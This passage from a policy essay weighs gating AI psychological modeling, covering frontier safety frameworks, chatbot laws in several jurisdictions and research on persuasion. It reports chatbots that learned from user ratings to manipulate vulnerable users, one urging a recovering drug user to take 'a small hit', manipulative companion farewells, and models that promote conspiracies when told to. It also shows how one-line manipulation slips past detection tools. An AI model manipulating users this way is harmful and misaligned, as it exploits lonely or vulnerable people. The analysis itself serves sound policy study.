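2. It compares the results with an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical capability level so that a model doesn't pass the critical level unnoticed between assessments.
3. If a model crosses the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response.
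4. If the model has reached the critical level, the company develops safeguards and tests whether people can get around them. The options include further safety training, monitoring, action against accounts and user verification.
5. The company writes a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body has to accept it before an outside release.

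User verification is only one option in this process, so a model could reach the manipulation level and still be available to anyone if DeepMind judged other safeguards to be enough. The company also considers how widely it will release the model and whether rivals already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. If they do, it may decide that its release adds little risk. That is a reasonable way for one company to decide, but it means a careless competitor can weaken the case for restricting access at other companies.

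### What Google DeepMind's manipulation level covers

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the manipulation level in September and still calls it exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

This definition seems to have been written with a propagandist or fraudster in mind. The framework defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", a term that would not fit a legal company whose chatbot has learned to prolong conversations. It also requires severe harm, while the lonely man loses some sleep and perhaps a friend. Version 3.1 adds lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm in weapons and AI research. It has none for manipulation, although DeepMind may add more. A threshold for emotional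 capture would fit better at this lower level than at the critical level.

DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach its manipulation threshold. This level is meant to prevent theft of the model and doesn't restrict who may talk to it. It builds on the second security level defined by the research organization RAND, adding protections against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, such as background checks and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders. DeepMind recommends the same level for models that reach its hacking and weapons thresholds, and higher levels for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

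It gives two reasons for not going further on manipulation: the harm would develop more slowly than in other domains, and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It therefore considers costly security that slows innovation unjustified. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, which found that persuasion fades, gives the first reason some support. If most of a chatbot's effect on political opinions disappears within months, other people have time to answer it.

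Both reasons are weaker for AI companions. Attachment also develops slowly, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial people became sadder about stopping as the weeks went by. Society's defenses depend on somebody noticing the problem, and while journalists might notice a false story spreading, nobody else reads the man's conversations with his companion.

The newsletter review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stricter security standard but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. This reliance matters more for manipulation than for hacking, because a hacking test shows whether the model broke into the system, while the company has to judge how much changed opinion counts as "substantial".

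### What the tests of Gemini found

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach the manipulation level or come near the alert threshold. In a test of 610 people, some talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments about the same topic. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

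Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kowal and colleagues' objection about wide margins of error applies here. With 421 people in the chatbot group and 189 in the flashcard group, the difference between the groups in the share who signed a petition would have a margin of error of up to about nine percentage points.

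The hacking results in the same report show how an alert threshold is supposed to work. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and crossed the threshold. DeepMind then gave it 13 challenges that were more realistic, and it completed none from start to finish. The company concluded that the model was below the critical level but kept its safeguards in place.

The manipulation test had little chance of detecting emotional capture. Participants had a conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, not months with a companion, and nobody measured whether they would miss it. DeepMind also focused on outcome harm and set aside process harm. That choice is consistent with the framework's focus on severe harm, but it means the test could miss a chatbot that exploited the man's fear every night.

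The finding is also a year old, and a negative result for one model is weak evidence about its successors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) presented a more advanced model only three months after that finding.

### Why OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. The company had also promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Under those rules, OpenAI would have had to withhold a sufficiently persuasive model until it reduced the danger.

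OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced an earlier version in April of that year, tracks three areas, and persuasion is not among them. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

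Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the persuasion category one of the best parts of the original framework, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. OpenAI did not even keep persuasion among its "research categories", the areas it studies in case they later need a threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a society-wide response, but he denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking the risk itself.

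His argument is stronger, because a usage policy doesn't replace a threshold. OpenAI can forbid a campaign from using ChatGPT to canvass voters without knowing whether its next model will be twice as persuasive as the last. It could have kept measuring persuasion and still relied on policies to limit it.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, partly restores the category. It lists harmful manipulation alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control over AI, but defines tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities only for the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address the risks better than testing beforehand.

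Monitoring could plausibly detect influence operations, because a campaign needs many accounts and a lot of similar text, and OpenAI can look for both. A companion that manipulates only a few vulnerable users, as the models in Williams and Carroll's simulations did, leaves much less evidence.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again. The announcement focuses on security, monitoring and alignment, and does not mention persuasion.

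### xAI and Anthropic

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, in the same part of the document as hacking and weapons. That is close to the way this debate frames psychological modeling, although a test of manipulation doesn't by itself restrict who can use the model.

Anthropic has access programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its summary of safety tests had headings for chemical and biological risks, cyber risks, agentic safety and alignment, but no separate heading for persuasion or manipulation of users. Its cyber program forbids use for some manipulative ends, whatever the customer's credentials. An approved penetration tester may ask Claude to write an exploit, but not to help with extortion or election interference.

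## Which uses do existing laws already restrict?

OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold by rewriting its own framework, but laws are harder to change. Several laws now cover AI systems that influence people or that people form relationships with. Most restrict what a system may do to people or where companies may offer it, and very few restrict how accurately it may model them. In most places with these laws, a company can sell an adult a chatbot that models his psychology very closely, as long as the company avoids certain uses of what the chatbot learns.

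### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans a short list of practices, and has applied since February 2025. The ban on manipulation, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU and those that use them there. A practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
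2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the ban requires outcome harm as well as process harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that it does not require anyone to have intended the manipulation. The ban could therefore cover chatbots that learn manipulative tactics from user ratings, as Williams and Carroll's models did, although a company could still dispute whether the techniques were "purposefully" manipulative. The Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so a banner disclosing that an AI companion uses emotional profiles would not automatically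 make the manipulation legal.

Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it has the same threshold of significant harm. It could protect a child or a person deep in debt. It probably wouldn't protect the lonely man, because European Commission guidelines don't count loneliness, which anyone can experience, as one of these vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, exploiting loneliness might still break the ban on manipulation.

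Significant harm can be psychological, and the preamble says it can accumulate over time. The preamble also allows lawful psychological treatment and ordinary advertising. A therapist's software can therefore work on a patient's fears in ways that would look suspicious in a retailer's software.

### Reading emotions at work and in schools

The EU comes closer to banning inference itself in workplaces and schools. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions there, except for medical or safety reasons, and the ban applies without proof of harm. An employer can't use a webcam to work out which employees are bored, even if it never acts on the result.

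The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. Its ban on emotion recognition at work therefore doesn't cover inferring an employee's boredom from the wording of their emails. This is a large exception for language models, which infer things about people mostly from text.

National authorities enforce Article 5 of the EU AI Act, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover.

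### The European code for powerful models

The EU also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models before anyone turns the models into products. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

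The code's safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models and requires signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. That helps explain why manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

For each risk, a signatory has to test the model, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and add safeguards if the model exceeds it. The signatory must send a report to the Commission's AI Office when it releases the model, keep monitoring afterward, and report serious incidents. The code suggests giving only vetted users access at first as one safeguard, so European law allows gated access but does not require it.

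This requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to a capability rule, because a developer has to measure what its model can do before anyone misuses it. But the code describes harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A company that keeps one man up too late doesn't fit that description. A company that did the same to a million lonely users might be covered, if regulators were willing to count them together.

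### California's rejected capability test

The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) proposed a much stricter capability rule. It would have banned companion chatbots for children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of behavior such as encouraging self-harm, offering unsupervised therapy, or putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. The legislature's analysis quotes a reply from Williams and Carroll's experiments, in which a chatbot urged a recovering drug user to take "a small hit" to get through his working week.

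Technology companies objected that no general-purpose model could meet the bill's standard. Advice on healthy eating may help most children but encourage an eating disorder in one, and a model can't identify that child unless the child reveals the risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether.

The objection has some force. Suppose one in every million of a chatbot's replies is dangerous, and children receive ten million replies a day. The company can foresee about ten dangerous replies a day, so the chatbot fails the test no matter how much work the company did to make it safe. A duty to take reasonable precautions would let a court consider that work.

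Newsom instead signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for customer service and some video games. The law uses this capability to define which chatbots it covers, but doesn't forbid the capability itself.

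Operators must tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

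### Adam's Law

In September 2026, Newsom signed a stricter law named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that the law is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

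The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires operators that allow children to take reasonable measures against a long list of behavior. A chatbot talking to a child should not:

- discourage the child from taking breaks, or suggest returning often
- express romantic interest, or claim to be conscious or capable of emotion
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship
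- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going
- use flattery out of proportion to the context

These rules cover much of what Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking chatbots did, and some of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. But they regulate conduct rather than capability. An operator must try to stop its chatbot from claiming a special understanding of a child, even though the chatbot may understand the child very well.

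By default, the rules also prevent a chatbot from using a child's earlier conversations in later ones, and only a parent can change this setting. Children aged 16 and 17 can return to stored conversations if the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. The defaults turn off push notifications and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Operators can't use what a child reveals about themselves in conversation to target advertising, though they may respond when a child shows interest in a product.

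An exception lets chatbots diagnose or treat children if federal regulators oversee them as medical devices. Whether the law allows a use therefore depends on the setting as well as the behavior, as in the clinical tier in the earlier example.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can also sue, but a claim for emotional harm must involve "serious emotional distress". Large operators must also arrange independent audits, the first by 2029.

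The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and removes SB 243's rules for known minors, but most of these duties don't begin until July 1. As signed, the law appears to leave California with no requirement for break reminders during the first half of 2027.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's first companion law has applied since November 2025, and it protects adults too. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companions to have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires them to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation (required at most once a day) and at least every three hours during it.

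The law defines a companion partly by its psychological behavior: remembering the user's preferences, asking about emotions without being prompted, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The law permits a chatbot that does all this if it gives the required notices and has the required protocol.

On October 28, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the banned features include building emotional dependency and that the law carries civil penalties of up to $25,000. The state's attorney general can seek to have a chatbot shut down and data destroyed, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Providers will have to offer a way to verify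 age without a government ID, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

Illinois restricts AI in a particular setting, therapy, rather than for a particular age group. Since August 2025, it has prohibited companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with a patient's written consent, for tasks such as keeping records of sessions. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with patients, "detect emotions or mental states", or write treatment plans they haven't reviewed. The state's professional licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

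Other states are moving quickly. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Congress has been slower. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House approved a package of children's online safety bills in June. A Senate committee later advanced rival proposals that covered chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

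### China's rules for humanlike AI

China regulates emotional relationships with AI for adults as well as children. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures covering services that imitate human personality and communication and interact with users emotionally. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), the draft included an alert after two hours of continuous use and security assessments for services with many users.

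The draft would also have barred providers from designing services to replace social contact or make users dependent, and from obstructing users who wanted to leave. More unusually, it would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Illinois forbids a therapist's software to detect a patient's mental state, while the Chinese draft would have required a companion app to detect its user's. A system has to recognize dependence to respond to it, but a company that measures dependence also learns which users it could exploit.

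The final measures appeared on April 10, 2026, and took effect on July 15. Five agencies issued them, including the internet regulator, the police ministry and the market regulator (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), they cover "continuous" emotional interaction, a narrower scope than the draft's. They probably wouldn't cover a sympathetic reply from an airline's chatbot.

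The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) considers emotional inducement the main target of the final measures. It argues that a system designed to meet someone's emotional needs over a long period can become a way to manipulate them. On this view, the risk lies in the relationship, whereas the EU's test depends on a harmful decision.

### How the rules compare

The table gives the position in December 2026.

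| Rule | Status | What triggers it | Main restriction or duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5: manipulation | In force | Distorted decisions and significant harm | Ban | National authorities |
| EU, Article 5: emotion recognition | In force | Biometric inference at work or in education | Ban, with medical and safety exceptions | National authorities |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Very powerful general-purpose model | Assess and reduce manipulation risk | AI Office |
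| Illinois | In force | Offering or providing therapy | Licensed professional must conduct it | State licensing department |
| California, SB 243 | In force | Chatbot that can meet social needs | Disclosure and suicide protocol | Injured users |
| California, Adam's Law | Most duties from July 2027 | Same, when children may use it | Limits on memory, time and emotional tactics | Prosecutors and families |
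| New York, 2025 law | In force | Companion that sustains a personal relationship | Notices and suicide protocol | Attorney general |
| New York, 2026 law | From January 2027 | Companion used by a minor | Ban on a dozen features | Attorney general |
| China | In force | Continuous emotional interaction | Limits on emotional inducement | Internet regulator and other agencies |

### The lonely man under three laws

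Suppose the man lives in Germany, and his chatbot tells him that people drift away but it never will. A regulator could argue that this line is manipulative and that it kept him talking when he would otherwise have gone to bed. Ten extra minutes on one night is not significant harm, but ten minutes every night for a year adds up to about 61 hours, and over that time he might sleep less and lose a friend. The regulator would then have to show that the chatbot was likely to cause this, when his loneliness might explain both the late nights and the lost friend. Fang and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their trial.

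If he lives in California, SB 243 requires the app to have a suicide protocol and to disclose that it is AI if he might reasonably think otherwise. He has never mentioned suicide and knows he is talking to software, so neither duty affects the line about people drifting away.

Adam's Law could affect him indirectly. From July 2027, an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. His chatbot would then lose its memory of earlier conversations, and the operator would have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging him to rely on it. Once the operator knew he was an adult, it could switch the memory back on. If it checked ages from the start, he would never have the protections. A lonely 17-year-old would lose them on turning 18, even if he was still lonely.

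Whether a chatbot company breaks Illinois's therapy law depends on how it describes its product. A company that advertises its chatbot as a therapist breaks the law, however kind the chatbot is. The law probably doesn't apply if the company calls the chatbot a friend, even if the chatbot talks with a user every night about their fear of abandonment.

The same Illinois law could block the most promising arrangement in the earlier example, where a clinic's chatbot drafts a note to the user's therapist about his late-night messages. The chatbot couldn't hold a therapeutic conversation with him, and identifying his fear so that it can be reported to the therapist might count as detecting a mental state. If so, Illinois would forbid the inference where a professional could use it to help him, while allowing it in an app that profits from his staying awake.

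Adults may get more protection from older consumer law. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection statutes in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. The man could complain that "it never will" is a false promise. That argument would fail if the chatbot said only that people tend to drift away and asked him to stay a little longer, because nothing in that message is clearly false. He would also struggle to prove what he lost because of it.

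## Would gating work, and what would it cost?

Existing laws do little for the lonely man, so developers might consider imposing a gate themselves. It would be worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than it caused by withholding help. Critics doubt that a gate could do this, though their objections vary in strength.

### Is there anything to gate?

The ability to read people is hard to separate from ordinary helpfulness. Someone who asks a chatbot to soften an email to her sister needs it to guess how the sister will take each sentence. A developer who restricted this ability everywhere would make the chatbot worse at tasks like this. If the developer restricted it only in specialized products, the general ones would still have it.

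A small trial suggests that a gate on specialized products might withhold little. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 44 people to a therapy chatbot and 60 to ordinary ChatGPT, with instructions to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Both groups were asked to have nine sessions over three weeks. Depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations with the therapy chatbot and 0.44 with ChatGPT, relative to a control group of 43 people who used neither. Neither group improved significantly on anxiety or well-being, and the trial was too small to rule out a real difference between the two chatbots.

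The best approach is to gate features and purposes rather than psychological understanding itself, because a developer can check for long-term memory or a companion persona without deciding where ordinary helpfulness ends and psychological modeling begins.

Gating features such as memory limits what companies collect and build, but not what a model can work out from a long text. A user can paste six months of messages into a chatbot that has no memory and get much the same close reading as from one that does. That is mostly his business if the messages are from his own conversations, but if they are his wife's, he may be looking for something to use against her, and a gate on memory won't stop him.

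### How much time does a gate buy?

A gate on closed models does nothing about open-weight ones, so its value depends partly on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the scores of the leading open-weight models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months as of October. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general capabilities index in early 2026.

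Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Running a capable model also takes powerful hardware, though Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year.

These estimates don't measure persuasion or insight into people. If similar lags apply to these abilities, a gate would provide a delay of roughly three to ten months. In computer security, that time can be very useful because companies can fix flaws in their software. A fear of abandonment that a model could exploit has no equivalent fix, although researchers could use the time to test the model and warn people about what it can do.

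The lag may also matter less for persuasion than for hacking. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in training compute makes a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. If the compute behind leading models grows fivefold a year, a model four months behind would be about 0.4 points less persuasive, and one ten months behind about 0.9 points less. Both gaps are small next to the average effect of about nine points. Post-training can add more, but anyone with an open-weight model can do some of it.

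Gated models no longer have a head start over open-weight models in creating emotional attachment. Kirk and colleagues made people attached to a version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024.

Defenders of gating can fairly answer that most people never retrain a model, and that a companion app with a million users is hard to hide whichever model it runs on. Lawmakers can regulate such an app directly, as California and New York do. Laws are much harder to enforce against a scammer with a downloaded model, so gating is weakest against the people with the worst intentions.

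### When the provider is the problem

A company that runs both a companion app and the gate will presumably approve itself. Three other remedies deal with the provider's own incentives.

One is a duty of loyalty, which lawyers and trustees already owe their clients. A lawyer can charge for her time, but she can't use a client's confidences to enrich herself at the client's expense. Under a similar duty, a chatbot company could use its knowledge that the man fears abandonment to help him, but not to lengthen his sessions. Such a duty would protect adults and, unlike the European ban on manipulation, need not require proof of significant harm.

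It is hard to decide what loyalty requires when the man says he wants to talk until two in the morning. A court that put his sleep ahead of his stated wishes would treat him like a child. The court could ask the narrower question of whether the company would have trained its chatbot to send this reply if the company gained nothing from his staying. That question is close to Klenk's test of indifference, and a company's training records could help answer it.

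Regulators could also limit what companies train for. A rule against rewarding a model for longer sessions or more frequent visits would be easier to check than a duty of loyalty, because the reward is written down. But it would not be enough, since Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate people from simulated user feedback alone. Companies could give less weight to ratings of single replies and ask users a month later whether their time with the chatbot was well spent. These answers would be slower and more expensive to collect, and people who had grown attached to the chatbot might still rate it generously.

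The well-being app Flourish shows that a company can design a chatbot to encourage contact between people, for example by suggesting that users pay someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to get the app or go without it for six weeks. Students with the app reported more positive moods, and their loneliness fell slightly faster, but the app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. De Freitas also led the study of manipulative farewells in companion apps.

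Outside audits could check whether companies keep such promises. De Freitas and colleagues' tests of companion apps already worked like an audit. An auditor could extend them by simulating pairs of users who say the same things, except that one also shows signs of loneliness. The chatbot may well be gentler with the lonely user, but if it also pressed that user harder to stay, the auditor would have evidence of targeting without reading any real person's conversations. However, a simulated user can't easily imitate a year-long relationship, so a company could pass the audit and still exploit its longest-standing customers.

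These remedies can be combined with gating. A developer could refuse to supply companion apps whose makers reject audits, for instance.

### What people would lose

The best evidence that persuasive AI can do good comes from research on conspiracy beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of dialogue, which took 8.4 minutes on average.

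Belief fell by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, it fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than among people who chatted about something else, and in the second, 12.3 points more. The change in the first experiment had not faded two months later. Most of the effect on policy opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had disappeared after five to ten months, but that is a longer follow-up.

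Gating emotional features might reduce this benefit only slightly. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points, but a model told to persuade without facts or arguments reduced it by only 3.8. Larger changes were associated with factual argument, not with rapport or appeals to empathy. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so warmth may still help a little.

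The model did need to understand what each person believed and why. A gate would affect that ability if it stopped a chatbot from tailoring its arguments, but not if it only removed companion personas or long-term memory.

The method also works on breaking news, when the model has less evidence to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with the model reduced belief in conspiracies about the events by about seven points, and worked better than a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, so the model relied more than usual on urging caution and asking questions.

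The same ability can increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o had about the same effect in both directions, so its safeguards gave almost no protection.

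Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments did much more. With that instruction, the model raised belief in the conspiracy by 4.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against it. The instruction removed about two thirds of the harmful effect and kept nearly all of the beneficial one, without checking anyone's identity. Even without it, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy when told to promote it, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied. For this use, restricting a model's output looks better than restricting access to it.

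The case for a gate is stronger in therapy, because mistakes can be dangerous. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, tested the chatbot Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the app for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, their anxiety by 31%, and their eating disorder concerns by 19%.

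These percentages describe changes among users, not differences from the waiting-list group, and some people improve without treatment. The trial also can't show whether the therapy itself helped or any attentive chatbot would have done as well.

Later reviews are more cautious. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* found that older, scripted chatbots had a modest effect on depression, but there were too few studies to draw a firm conclusion about language models. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of interventions using language models had been rigorously tested for efficacy. It also cites a review that found chatbots had no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. In another study it cites, 34.4% of conversations with popular character chatbots made simulated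 vulnerable users' measured mental health worse.

Therabot is already behind something like a gate. In July 2026, it was still in testing, with several clinical trials finishing or about to start. Its developers want clinicians to oversee such systems, according to Dartmouth, but also point out that there are far too few therapists. Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get even minimally adequate treatment. A chatbot available only through clinics would probably not reach most of the others. They could still talk to ChatGPT, and if it works about as well, gating Therabot would neither harm nor protect them much.

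### Who gets through the gate?

A check on customers favors those who can easily pass it, such as a ministry or a large landlord that can supply registration papers, a lawyer and a respectable purpose. A tenants' association may have none of these, and could end up negotiating against an AI far more persuasive than its own. Political campaigns raise the same worry, since a campaign with the only good chatbot would have an advantage its rival couldn't match.

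Powerful customers may also reject conditions on access. When Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused to accept any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

Developers could reduce the problem by restricting uses instead of choosing users. A ban on covert political persuasion that applied to every customer would not favor the campaign with the best lawyers. For uses that need approval, developers could publish the names of approved organizations and what each may do, so that rivals and journalists could object. A developer could still use its own model however it liked unless the law applied the same rules to it.

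Open release wouldn't distribute this power evenly either. Giving both campaigns the same model would help the poorer one, but the richer one could still pay to reach more people with it.

### Does understanding people favor defense?

Some people argue that better theory of mind would help the targets of manipulation more than the manipulators. They say spotting manipulation only requires recognizing a pattern, while manipulating someone requires deception that adapts to the person and holds up over time. If they are right, gating psychological modeling could leave people less safe.

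Suppose one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, and a warning tool classifies each message correctly 74% of the time, about the average accuracy of automated lie detectors. If it checked one message from each of 1,000 conversations, it would flag about seven of the ten manipulators but also about 257 honest speakers, and most users would soon switch it off.

Having to keep up a deception does make a manipulator easier to catch. Suppose the tool now reads twenty messages from each conversation and warns the user only if at least eleven look manipulative. If its errors are independent and manipulators manipulate in every message, it will catch nearly all ten manipulators and wrongly flag only about five honest speakers.

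But neither assumption is safe. A tool that misclassifies a friend's warmth as flattery will probably repeat the error all evening. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in only about 30% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies, even when the model was instructed to use them. A companion that used one manipulative line a night would stay far below the tool's threshold.

Manipulators can also avoid saying anything false. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, even the most accurate quarter of conversations increased belief in them, because a model can select true facts that suggest a false conclusion. A tool that checked each claim separately would miss this.

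General warnings don't seem to help much. In Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts* experiments, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, with belief falling by 9.1 points with the warning and 10.9 without it. That is welcome when the AI has good evidence, but knowing that someone wants to persuade them may not help people resist a bad argument.

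Specific corrections worked much better. After a model without safeguards argued for a conspiracy, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Corrections after an honest conversation did not undo its effect, so the second conversation was not simply reversing whatever people had just heard.

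This is encouraging, but the second AI had an easy task. It already had the information that the first had misled people, and it could reply immediately. A tool for the public would have to detect the deception by itself, before the person sent any money.

A warning tool might tell the lonely man that his companion app has mentioned people leaving him on nine of the past ten nights. To do that, it would need access to his messages and a good understanding of what he fears. A gate should therefore exempt defensive tools, or it could prevent an independent app from recognizing the tactics that the companion app uses on him. But an exempt tool that reads all his messages could exploit him too.

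### When would gating beat open release with monitoring?

Under open release with monitoring, anyone can use an ability, and the developer looks for misuse and closes offending accounts. ("Open" here means open to all customers, not open-weight.) Let B be the total benefit of open release, and H the harm it would do without monitoring. Suppose a gate preserves a share r of the benefit and prevents a share s of the harm, while monitoring preserves all the benefit and prevents a share m of the harm. Gating is better when:

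(s − m)H > (1 − r)B

The left side is the extra harm the gate prevents, and the right side is the benefit it withholds. The table applies the formula to three kinds of gate. Its numbers are invented, except for the clinic's r, which uses the 23% treatment estimate.

| What the developer gates | r | s | m | Gating is better if harm exceeds |
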